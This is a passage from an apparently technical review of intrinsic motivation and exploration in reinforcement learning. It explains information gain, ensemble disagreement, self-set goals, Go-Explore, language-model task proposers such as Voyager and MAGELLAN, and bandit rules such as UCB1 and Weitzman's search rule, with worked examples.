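For example, an agent thinks a button either always opens a door or never does, and gives each explanation a probability of one half. When it presses the button and the door opens, it gains 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, of information. A second press gains it nothing. Tossing a coin it already knows is fair also gains it nothing, even though each toss is unpredictable, because the result does not change what the agent believes about the coin.

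With a neural network, the explanations are all the possible settings of its weights, and the exact calculation has to average over all of them, so Houthooft and colleagues use an approximation. Their network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, treats the weights as independent, and calculates how far one observation would shift them. They also show that if the approximation were perfect, Schmidhuber's compression measure would become the same divergence with old and new beliefs swapped. In their experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

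The signal is therefore only as good as the approximation used to compute it. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's network with one that represents uncertainty better and kept the rest of the agent the same. The agent then explored considerably more efficiently on all three test tasks.

In the 270-step vest task without noise, Pathak and colleagues list an average score of 46 per cent for VIME, 26 per cent for the same learning algorithm without VIME, and 100 per cent for their own module. They took the VIME figures from another paper that used a different learning algorithm, so these are only roughly comparable with the module's score.

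Even with an exact calculation, an agent would not ignore the television immediately. It has to learn how often each of the 100 channels appears, which takes hundreds of presses, and it gains a little information from each press.

### Disagreement among models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) avoids calculating beliefs by training several forward models on the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

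reward = variance of (prediction 1, prediction 2, …, prediction k)

In an unfamiliar situation, the models have had no relevant training, so their predictions differ. With training, their predictions converge on the right answer or, if the outcome is random, on its average. Suppose a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. Before training, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.06. After enough training, all three predict 0.5. Their squared error is always 0.25, but the reward is zero because their predictions are the same.

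This takes a lot of data, because models trained on a few random outcomes each fit different chance patterns. If each model learned from its own ten screens, their predictions would still have a variance of about 0.025, nearly half the value before training.

The models can also agree too early. If they share a design and were trained on the same observations, they may all make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent has never visited, and the agent will have no reason to go there.

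### Three activities compared

Suppose a robot arm has tried three activities 100 times each. It has mastered switching on a lamp, with a steady error of 0.01. It is learning to throw a ball into a cup, and its error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. It also rolls a die, with a steady error of 0.9.

The first two rows of the table follow from these errors. For information gain, suppose the robot has two theories of how the ball flies, and its latest throw moves their probabilities from 50:50 to 80:20. For disagreement, suppose its three models predict success on the next throw with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot's beliefs about the lamp and the die are settled, and its models make the same predictions as each other about both. The last row is the novelty bonus 1/√N.

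| Signal | Lamp (mastered) | Ball (learnable) | Die (random) | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest prediction error | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Die |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Ball |
| Information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | Ball |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | Ball |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No preference |

The die scores highest on prediction error because that signal doesn't measure whether the error can fall. The ball scores highest on the next three signals because it is the only activity still changing the robot's model. If the error on the ball later levels off at 0.2 because the arm's motor is imprecise, these signals drop to zero and the robot can move on.

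Novelty looks useless in this example only because the robot has tried everything equally often. If someone hands it a whistle, it has no past errors with the whistle from which to calculate progress. But the novelty bonus is highest for the whistle, so the robot will at least try it.

### Which signal suits which aim?

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated mazes of 100 states. Three were novelty, surprisal and information gain. The fourth, *empowerment*, favours states where the agent's actions have many different and predictable results. The fifth combines surprisal with varied behaviour, and the sixth is a variant of novelty that also rewards passing through bottlenecks.

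They scored each agent against three aims of curiosity:

- discovering every state quickly
- building an accurate model of where each action leads
- visiting all states equally often, so that the agent never neglects any place for long

No reward was best everywhere, and the layout of the maze made a big difference.

| Room added to the maze | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| One that is easy to enter and hard to leave | Novelty discovers states fastest. Surprisal and information gain keep trying new actions, many of which lead back to the room. |
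| One with exits to many distant places | Surprisal and information gain build better models. Novelty avoids returning to the room often enough to learn its exits. |
| One where actions have random results | The surprisal agent learns the maze and then stays in the room, as the noisy-TV problem predicts. |

Novelty was among the best rewards when the states lay in a single line, but among the worst for discovery and model accuracy when the maze branched at every step, because the agent followed one novel path and missed the parallel ones.

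Gruaz and colleagues then varied the branching, number of rooms and room size to produce 135 types of maze, and ran each agent in 100 mazes of each type. On average, information gain was best for discovery and model accuracy, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. Empowerment did badly throughout because unfamiliar places look to the agent like places it cannot control.

They also tested a weighted sum:

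reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, this agent came close to the best single reward on all three aims in almost every type of maze. It also did well at finding an extrinsic reward, whether the reward was there from the start or appeared after 2,000 steps. Each signal compensates for the other's weaknesses. Information gain vanishes once the agent knows the maze, so an agent that relies on it alone ends up moving at random, but adding novelty keeps it circulating.

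The result may not carry over to harder settings. The agents remembered every transition perfectly and could calculate information gain exactly, which VIME has to approximate. For each combination of reward, aim and maze type, Gruaz and colleagues also tuned how randomly the agent acted, which an agent in an unknown environment could not do. They did not test learning progress or disagreement.

### Surprise in a search over hypotheses

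*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a measure of belief change to scientific hypotheses. The system receives a dataset but no research question. It uses the language model GPT-4o to propose a hypothesis, write a program that tests it on the data, and interpret the result.

To find out what the model believes, the system asks it several times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the test result and asks again. Suppose it asks ten times in each round. If the model answers "true" 8 times before the test and once after it, the system calculates its belief as follows:

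belief before = (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 0.75

belief after = (1 + 8 + 1)/(2 + 20) = 0.45

The 1 and the 2 make a hypothesis start at 0.5 before the system has asked about it. Each figure comes from a probability distribution, and the divergence between the two distributions is the *Bayesian surprise*. AutoDiscovery counts a hypothesis as surprising only if the belief crosses 0.5, as it does here. With three "true" answers after the test instead of one, the belief would be 0.55, and the hypothesis would not count.

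The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. To choose where to continue, the system adds a branch's share of surprising results to a bonus for branches it has tested less:

score = surprising results/tests + C√(2 log(tests of parent)/tests)

With C = 1 and 50 tests of the parent, a branch with 4 surprising results in 10 tests scores 1.28, and one with 20 in 40 scores 0.94. The system continues from the first branch, despite its lower success rate, because it has explored that branch less. It also limits how many new hypotheses it can attach to any one point, so that the search is not concentrated in one place.

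Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising hypotheses than the other search methods, which used the same language model and reward. It did best on 17 of the datasets.

People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field then judged hypotheses from four datasets, with three people judging each hypothesis. The table compares Bayesian surprise with three simpler rewards, for which the system asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

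| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

Measuring a change of belief was far better at finding things that surprise people than asking the model for its opinion. The 67 per cent figure is slightly doubtful, because the figures for judges with low, medium and high familiarity with the topic are all lower, between 62 and 66 per cent. The other columns show a more serious limitation, which is that people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the rest.

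A form of the noisy-TV problem can also arise when a system searches data for surprises. If it tests 500 false hypotheses and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 25 of them will appear true. In most of AutoDiscovery's surprises, the data instead failed to support something the model believed, but a small dataset can easily miss a real effect. People who checked 175 of the system's experiments on one dataset for Agarwal and colleagues judged about 98 per cent to be valid and correctly programmed. But a correctly programmed test can still produce a positive result by chance, which the system would reward as a discovery unless it repeated the test on new data.

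## How does an unexplored region become an objective?

A bonus for novelty or learning draws an agent towards a region but doesn't specify what the agent should achieve there. An agent that earns a bonus near a locked door may wander past the door for hours. To learn to open it, the agent needs a target that it can retry after failing, which researchers usually call a *goal*.

### The parts of a goal

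An agent that sets its own goals needs a *goal space*, which is the set of goals it can choose from. It also needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the current state and the goal as inputs so that one policy can pursue many goals, and a *test of success* to score each attempt. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines a goal as a description paired with a reward function that depends on it. The reward function is needed because a description such as "go to the door" doesn't specify how close the agent has to get.

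Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a simple test:

reward = 1 if distance(f(state), goal) ≤ ε, otherwise 0

The function f keeps only the part of the state that the goal concerns. For example, one agent is a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 41 numbers, but its goals are just positions on the floor. It succeeds if it gets within 0.5 units of the target. An attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, so the expected return for a goal is the probability of reaching it.

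A goal does not have to be a place. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot that pushes a ball around a walled area. Each goal consists of a target movement for the ball and two weights, α and β:

reward = α e^(−‖target movement − actual movement‖²) + β × (smallest distance to a wall) + (1 − α − β) e^(−energy²)

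With α at 0.5 and β at 0, the robot has to move the ball as specified while using little energy. With α at 0 and β at 1, it only has to stay away from the walls. The robot can therefore give itself a new task by changing a few numbers, without a programmer writing a new reward. But it can also set itself impossible tasks, such as moving the ball 100 units in an area 10 units wide, and it does not know in advance which ones are impossible.

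### The goal exploration cycle

In the 2022 version of the same paper, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues set out a general procedure, the *intrinsically motivated goal exploration process*. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It samples a goal from the goal space.
2. It attempts the goal, using its current policy with some random variation.
3. It records what happened and scores the outcome.
4. It updates the sampler, so that goals with a higher intrinsic reward become more likely.

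Meanwhile, a second process trains the policy on all the recorded attempts. A failed attempt is still useful because the agent can score its outcome against every other goal. If the robot tries to push the ball right and the ball rolls left, the robot has learned something about pushing it left.

Forestier and colleagues tested the procedure in an arena built in the game *Minecraft*. The agent could pick up a pickaxe, use it to break a row of blocks, and then push a cart that stood behind them. Agents that acted at random found the pickaxe in 0.04 per cent of episodes, broke a block in 0.00025 per cent, and never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Goals made each discovery much more likely:

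| What the agent's goals were about | What it discovered by accident | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position | The pickaxe | About 10% of attempts |
| The pickaxe | How to break blocks | About 1% |
| The blocks | The cart | About 8% |

The agent reached the cart by pursuing goals unrelated to carts. Agents that set themselves only cart goals never moved it, because they had no way to make a first success likely.

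These agents had a separate goal space for each object. In a simulated task with sticks and toys, Forestier and colleagues compared this with a single space in which each goal specified what should happen to every object at once. Such a goal might require pushing one toy left and another right in the same movement, which may be impossible. Agents with separate spaces moved a magnetic stick to about 60 per cent of its possible positions, compared with about 10 per cent for agents with the single space. However, the researchers had supplied the list of objects, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar codebase would first have to work out what the "objects" are.

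### Three rules for choosing goals

The simplest sampler picks goals at random, which works badly if most of the goal space is out of reach. In one of Florensa and colleagues' tests, the agent could reach only 0.023 per cent of a six-dimensional goal space, so nearly every attempt at a random goal would be wasted.

Goal GAN, a method by Florensa and colleagues, chooses goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches sometimes but not always. After each round of training, it calculates the success rate for every goal the agent attempted and labels a goal as suitable if the rate is between 0.1 and 0.9. It then uses these labels to train one neural network to recognise suitable goals and another to produce new goals that the first classifies as suitable. A third of the goals in each round come from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned.

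In a maze with several branching paths, the agent's average success rate over all reachable positions rose from 1.4 per cent after the first round to 53 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after a hundred. The four-legged robot also learned faster with Goal GAN than with random goals. When the robot was instead rewarded for being closer to its target, it stood still to avoid moving further away.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, explains that intermediate difficulty is a proxy for learning progress. This works only if practice can turn partial success into full success, so Florensa and colleagues assume that the agent can learn to reach any reachable goal reliably. If success at a goal depends on a coin toss, its success rate stays at 50 per cent and the agent never stops practising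 it, which is another case of the noisy-TV problem.

**Rarely reached states.** A second rule ignores difficulty and picks targets from the edge of the agent's experience. Pong and colleagues' method Skew-Fit (2019) trains a model of the states the agent has reached and reweights each one by

weight = p^α

where p is the state's probability under the model and α lies between −1 and 0. At α = −1, common and rare states become equally likely targets. While attempting the rare ones, the agent stumbles on states further out, which then become possible targets too. Pitis and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration* (2020) goes further. It looks through a sample of reached states, drops those the agent is unlikely to reach again, and selects the rarest of the rest.

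Both methods base their goals on states the agent has reached, so they avoid most impossible goals. But a state can also be rare because the agent got there by luck, and then practice may not help.

The third rule, **learning progress**, picks goals on which the agent's success rate, or some other measure of competence, is changing fastest. In the experiments with sticks and toys, Forestier and colleagues' agent chose an object at random 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it chose each object with a probability proportional to the agent's recent progress in controlling that object. It moved the magnetic stick to 62 per cent of its possible positions, compared with 37 per cent for an agent that always chose objects at random. In *Minecraft*, too, it explored significantly more than the random agent for every object. In a later test of skill, it was significantly better at placing the pickaxe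 but not at placing the cart.

In the simulated tasks, a fixed sequence of objects that the researchers ordered from easiest to hardest did slightly better than learning progress. On a real robot arm with joysticks, learning progress was better for two of the objects and similar for most of the others. The main advantage of learning progress is therefore that nobody has to know the right sequence beforehand.

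Florensa and colleagues found that Goal GAN, which chooses goals by difficulty, learned faster than SAGG-RIAC, an older method based on learning progress. They attributed SAGG-RIAC's weakness to how it repeatedly splits the goal space into regions and gradually concentrates on areas it has already split many times. The result therefore doesn't show that difficulty is a better guide than progress, especially since the researchers had to adapt SAGG-RIAC to their tasks.

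### One table, three choices

Suppose the ball-pushing robot has attempted each of five goals 40 times, and the ball has reached each goal only when the robot was aiming for it. The gate swings at random and blocks half of all shots, however good they are.

| Target for the ball | Successes in attempts 1–20 | Successes in attempts 21–40 | Latest success rate | Change | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
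| Near wall | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 | |
| Through the gate | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 | Intermediate difficulty |
| Top of the ramp | 7 | 19 | 95% | +60 points | Learning progress |
| Far corner | 0 | 1 | 5% | +5 points | Rarest reached state |
| On top of a table | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | |

Goal GAN's rule selects the gate because it is the only goal with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent, although the robot has nothing more to learn there. The learning-progress rule selects the ramp, but this choice is slightly out of date because the robot can improve there by only five more points. Its progress will soon fall, and it will move on. The rule has this weakness because nobody can measure future progress, so agents use past progress instead.

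The ball has reached the far corner least often, in one of 87 successes. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration* would pick the corner unless the agent judged it too hard to reach again. Skew-Fit, with α at −1, would raise the corner's share of the targets from about 1 per cent to 25 per cent. The corner may be the best choice because the robot has most left to learn there, but the table can't show whether the one success was luck.

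None of the rules selects the table top. If a much better technique would let the robot reach it, the robot would have to discover that while pursuing another objective.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Choosing a distant goal is of little use if the agent rarely gets there. An agent that adds random actions throughout an attempt often goes wrong on the way to the frontier, before it can try anything new. Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to separate the journey from the exploration. It repeats four steps:

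1. It picks a cell from its archive of reached situations, favouring cells it has visited less often.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there, in the basic version by taking random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old route.

In the basic version, the agent returns by loading a saved state of the game. In the corridor of 20 rooms, an agent that guesses buttons at random but can save its position in each new room needs an average of two guesses per room, or 40 in total. The agent with memory, which had to walk back after every mistake, needed at most 230 steps, compared with about 2.1 million for pure guessing. Remembering how to return therefore matters far more in this corridor than being able to reload.

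Walking back is harder when the same actions don't always have the same result. Go-Explore's best-known scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with and without knowledge of the game, both come from agents that explored by reloading saved states. The higher score is above the human record of about 1.2 million. Go-Explore also used reloading to explore the Atari games where earlier algorithms had fallen short of the average human, and it beat the average human in all of them. After exploration, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to reproduce the best routes and tested it without reloading, in games with added randomness.

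Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never reloads a saved state. It trains a goal-conditioned policy to return to each cell by travelling from cell to cell. With cells based on knowledge of the games, it averaged about 98,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,000 on *Pitfall!*. This result is more relevant to a robot, which cannot reload an earlier state after dropping a cup. A software agent can restore a copy of a billing program after each experiment, but it cannot take back an invoice it has sent to a customer.

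### Goals in words

The goals described so far are mostly positions, movements or game screens, and a designer chose their form. Schmidhuber proposed a much broader goal space in *PowerPlay* (2011). His system searches through possible tasks and possible changes to its own problem-solving program. It looks for the simplest pair in which the changed program solves a task that the old one could not, while still solving every earlier task. In principle, the system can invent any task a computer can check. But a new task can be trivial and still qualify, and checking that the system has kept its old skills takes more work as it learns more tasks. Forestier and colleagues note that early work on this approach concentrated on theory and abstract problems.

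A language model can propose tasks that a person would recognise as sensible next steps. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to control a *Minecraft* player. The program gives GPT-4 the player's inventory, what is nearby, and which tasks the player has completed or failed. GPT-4 then suggests the next task, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible, and writes code to carry it out. The program stores working code for reuse. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's suggestions with tasks in random order, the player discovered 93 per cent fewer kinds of item. The order of tasks therefore matters a great deal, but GPT-4 may have learned a good order from the many guides people have written about *Minecraft*.

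*OMNI* (2023), by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a language model to judge tasks. It addresses a weakness of choosing tasks by learning progress alone, since an agent can make progress on endless pointless variations. After learning to collect two pieces of wood, it can learn to collect three, then four. OMNI gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. The agent then chooses mainly among those, according to its learning progress. In a simplified game similar to *Minecraft*, agents using OMNI learned more than agents using learning progress alone.

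With thousands of goals in words, measuring progress becomes a problem of its own. Testing the agent on every goal takes too long, but if it updates its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, it misses what it has learned from similar ones. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. They keep older copies of this predictor and calculate

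progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

When the agent gets better at growing one plant, the predictor also raises its estimates for similar plants. Because the score uses an absolute value, a goal also scores highly if the agent is forgetting how to reach it.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a text game called Little-Zoo, in which water grows plants, plants feed herbivores and herbivores feed carnivores. The agent had 25,000 goals, each combining an instruction with a set of available objects. In 20,000 of them, the instruction was impossible to carry out with those objects, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. During 500,000 training episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category.

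A competing method that used goal groups defined by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN. It could discard all the impossible goals together because they were in one group, whereas MAGELLAN had to discover them by sampling individual goals. On goals the agent had not practised, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN was much less accurate on carnivores, with an error of 0.30. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

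MAGELLAN chooses among goals that people have supplied. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues have one language model both write programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer checks the answers. As the writer of a puzzle, the model earns

reward = 1 − average success rate

unless every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, in which case it earns nothing. This is close to Goal GAN's rule, except that it favours the hardest puzzles the model can still sometimes solve.

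### Does a language model only repeat human preferences?

A language model learns what counts as interesting from text that people wrote, so critics can object that it will send an agent where people have already looked and away from whatever nobody has written about. This reliance on human taste is partly deliberate in OMNI, whose name stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", because it rules out repetitive tasks such as collecting a fourth piece of wood.

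The objection applies mainly to systems that rely on the model's opinion. MAGELLAN uses the model to predict which goals the agent can reach, and corrects those predictions with the results of the agent's own attempts. Before training, the model's internal representation of the goals showed no visible structure. Afterwards, in the run that Gaven and colleagues examined, similar goals formed clusters and most impossible goals lay apart from the rest. Results were poor when they kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network on top of it, so what the model had learned from human text was not enough to make these predictions. In *Absolute Zero*, the puzzle writer's reward also depends on measured success rates, not on what people would think of the puzzles.

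A model's opinion of what is interesting may not match human preferences very well. In the AutoDiscovery experiments, rewarding that opinion produced hardly any more hypotheses that interested people than rewarding a measured change in belief. If the model had a good sense of what interests people, rewarding its opinion should have produced clearly more of them.

The objection applies more strongly to how goals are proposed. An agent can measure its progress only on goals that have been proposed, so choosing well among them cannot make up for any that were left out. MAGELLAN and Forestier and colleagues' agents make some choices at random, which protects them against a bad estimate of progress but cannot add a goal missing from the goal space.

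Human knowledge also helps in the tests so far. Gaven and colleagues designed Little-Zoo so that common sense would help, and *Voyager* plays a game that its model's training data probably described. A harder test would use a world whose rules contradict common sense, where plants die if watered and lions eat grass. If a language model's proposals still beat random ones there, they would have to be based partly on the agent's own discoveries.

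## How much effort should each objective get, and when should the search stop?

An agent with several objectives must divide its interaction budget among them. Statisticians study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm's payouts vary around an average that the gambler can learn only by pulling that arm. For an exploring agent, each objective is an arm and each *probe* (one attempt, test or query) is a pull. The payout is the score the agent gives the probe, such as 1 for a useful finding and 0 for nothing.

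### UCB1: giving uncertain objectives the benefit of the doubt

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published the best-known rule, UCB1, in 2002. The agent probes every objective once. From then on, it always probes the objective with the highest

score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

The mean is the objective's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has probed this objective n times and made t probes in total. The square root is large for an objective with few probes and shrinks as the agent learns more about it.

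Suppose objective A has averaged 0.30 over 50 probes and objective B has averaged 0.20 over 5, so t is 55:

A: 0.30 + √(2 ln 55 / 50) = 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70

B: 0.20 + √(2 ln 55 / 5) = 0.20 + 1.27 = 1.47

The agent probes B next, although B has the lower average. If both averages stayed the same, B would get 28 probes in a row before the agent went back to A.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains the score as an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true average very probably does not exceed. After five probes, B could still be much better than it looks. Probing it further will either benefit the agent or soon show that B is not good. The textbook uses 1.5 where the formula above has 2, so the constant does not have to be exactly 2. AutoDiscovery, the system that searches for surprising hypotheses, chooses its branches with the same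 formula, with an adjustable constant in front of the square root.

UCB1 comes with a guarantee. Its *regret*, the payoff it loses by not always probing the best arm, grows only with the logarithm of the number of probes, and according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) no rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. But the guarantee is of little use to an agent with a small budget. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) gives the bound on the expected number of probes that UCB1 spends on a worse arm:

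8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

T is the total number of probes, and Δ is the gap between that arm's true average and the best one. For a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 total probes, the bound is about 5,500, which is more probes than the agent makes. The bound is smaller than T only after about 7,100 probes. UCB1 usually does much better than its bound, but an agent whose probes each take an hour may have only fifty.

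With so few probes, the square-root term outweighs the averages. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) describes how this affects searches in which a language model improves candidate solutions step by step. The agent opens one unpromising branch after another before it has developed a good one. The paper proposes ExTS, which uses the scores of existing branches to estimate the value of a new one, and opens it only if the starting point is good enough to justify the effort. Across four kinds of task, including code generation and working out the structure of molecules, ExTS improved on other tree searches by an average of 5.5 per cent.

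### Successive halving

UCB1 is designed to collect as much payoff as possible during the search. An agent that is only scouting may instead need to identify the best objective by the time its probes run out, which *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2021) calls *best-arm identification*.

Successive halving is a simple method for this. The agent gives every objective the same number of probes, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) sets the number of probes per objective in each round at

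probes each = budget / (objectives left × number of rounds)

rounded down. With 16 objectives and 64 probes there are four rounds, and each round uses 16 probes.

| Round | Objectives left | Probes each | Total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

An equal split would give every objective four probes. Halving gives the two finalists 15 each, which makes the last and hardest comparison much more reliable.

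The drawback of halving is that it drops half of the objectives after a single probe. An objective that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of failing that probe. Slow starters fare worse. A skill that fails on its first five attempts and succeeds on every one after that would have failed all three of its attempts by the second cut, so halving would drop it unless most of its rivals had failed too. Halving finds the best objective only if that objective is in the top half after one probe, in the top four after three and in the top two after seven.

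Starting with fewer objectives gives each one more probes before the first cut. With four instead of 16, the same 64 probes allow eight each, and the slow skill would have succeeded three times by then. But the agent never tries the other twelve objectives. It can also double the budget and run the procedure again if the winner is not good enough. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification* puts the worst case for doubling at twice the budget that was needed, so the agent doesn't have to guess the right budget.

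Halving saves a lot of work when each probe takes a lot of computation. *AgonAlpha* (2026), a system that searches for trading signals, uses a UCB rule to decide which line of ideas to extend. It then holds a tournament among 16 candidates, cutting them to 8, 4, 2 and 1. The tournament takes 31 simulations, compared with 80 if all 16 candidates stayed in for five rounds. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) applies a similar filter to designs for machine-learning models, where a complete search can use thousands of hours of processor time. The system tests its proposals on small training sets and fully trains only those that pass. Here too, the filter may discard slow starters, because a design that is better only with a lot of data will look mediocre in a small test.

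### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Neither UCB1 nor halving includes a rule for stopping before the budget runs out. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, derived one for a problem about closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown prize and costs something to open. The searcher knows the odds of each possible prize in every box, opens boxes one at a time, and keeps only the best prize found.

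Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*, z. This is the prize that would make the searcher indifferent to opening the box if she already had it in hand:

cost = expected gain above z

Suppose a search takes effort worth 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding something worth 10. The equation is 1 = 0.3 × (10 − z), so z is about 6.67. An agent that already has a find worth 5 should make the search, because a 30 per cent chance of gaining 5 more is worth 1.5. If its find is worth 8, it can gain only 2 more, so the chance is worth 0.6 and the agent should not search.

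The whole strategy, then, is that the agent searches next wherever z is highest and stops when its best find exceeds every remaining z.

| Objective | Cost | Possible find | Chance | Expected net gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 30% | 2.0 | 6.67 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 80% | 3.8 | 4.75 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 50% | 2.0 | 4.00 |

Weitzman's rule starts with A, even though B has the highest expected net gain. If A yields 10, the agent stops. If A yields nothing, it searches B and stops if it finds 6, because C's z is only 4. This plan earns 4.94 on average, while the best plan that starts with B earns 4.64.

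The order matters because a success at A makes searching B unnecessary, and B is still available if A fails. More generally, an option with a small chance of a large reward is worth trying early. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one technology that will certainly save it some money, or another that has a 20 per cent chance of saving far more and otherwise saves nothing. If the company can develop only one, the safe technology is worth almost three times as much. If it can develop both in turn, it should start with the risky one.

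The rule is even simpler in a search for one hidden thing, such as the cause of a fault. The agent should look first where the chance of success per unit of effort is highest. Suppose the agent with the billing program gives the payment code a 50 per cent chance of containing the fault and would need 20 commands to check it. The tax code has a 20 per cent chance and would take 4 commands. The chance of finding the fault is 5 per cent per command in the tax code and 2.5 per cent in the payment code, so the agent should check the tax code first. With that order, the search takes 20 commands on average, compared with 22 if the agent starts with the payment code.

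Exploration violates most of the assumptions Weitzman lists for his rule. The rule assumes the agent knows the odds for each objective, but an agent that knew them would have much less need to explore. It can use estimates instead, but these are poorest for the objectives it knows least about.

The prizes must also be independent. In a codebase they rarely are, because a test of the payment code may show that the tax code is sound as well. Weitzman thought the searcher should probably open a box earlier if its contents give information about other boxes, but he could not turn this into a simple rule.

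A fixed interaction budget is also a problem, because Weitzman's rule gives the best order only if the searcher is free to open every box. In the technology example, a limit of one project changes the right choice. The model also excludes parallel search, so it doesn't cover several scouts working at once, and it doesn't let the searcher abandon a box halfway. It counts only the best find, which suits a search for one good design but not the mapping of a building, where every room adds to the result. Weitzman still expected something like his rule to remain part of any good search strategy, and using it as a rough ranking of what to try next requires little more than each option's cost, chance of success and reward.

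### Payoffs that change as the agent learns

UCB1 assumes that each arm's true average payoff does not change, but if the payoff is learning progress, the average falls as the agent masters a skill. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) uses a bandit to choose training tasks by learning progress and treats the payoffs as nonstationary for this reason.

A plain average then reacts too slowly. Suppose a skill has brought progress of 0.10 per attempt for 50 attempts, and the agent then masters it, so that progress drops to zero. After ten more attempts, the plain average is still 0.083. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent results:

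new estimate = α × latest payoff + (1 − α) × old estimate

With α at 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.035 after ten attempts and to 0.0005 after fifty, when the plain average would be 0.05.

Forgetting old results makes the estimate noisier. With α at 0.1, it is about as noisy as a plain average of only 19 results, and learning progress is a noisy signal to begin with. To reduce the noise, one version of the teacher-student method practises a task several times, fits a line to the scores and uses the slope as the payoff. The agent also has to retry neglected tasks now and then, because otherwise it can't notice that one of them has become learnable. The method therefore picks a task at random some of the time, or gives every task a chance of being picked that rises with its estimate. Agent57, an agent for Atari games, uses a bandit over recent results to decide how strongly to explore.

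*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) argues that using learning progress itself as the payoff wastes training. Its alternative, based on how far the learner has mastered each task, did significantly better than teacher-student methods in its tests. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) treats the subject areas in a language model's training as arms, with a moving average for each, and points out that earlier methods reward progress in the chosen area regardless of whether it helps in the others. This is Weitzman's problem of linked boxes again, and a bandit can partly account for it if the payoff includes the benefit to other areas.

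Changing the payoff can also deal with drift. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin describe a system that improves computer programs by asking several language models for changes. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, treat each model as an arm of a UCB1 bandit. Good scores become more common as the programs improve, so the raw score would favour whichever model the system used last. They use the improvement instead:

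payoff = e^max(new score − baseline, 0) − 1

The baseline is the higher of the original program's score and the score of the program the model started from. One improvement of 1 earns 1.72, while ten improvements of 0.1 earn 1.05 in total, so the rule favours models that make risky changes.

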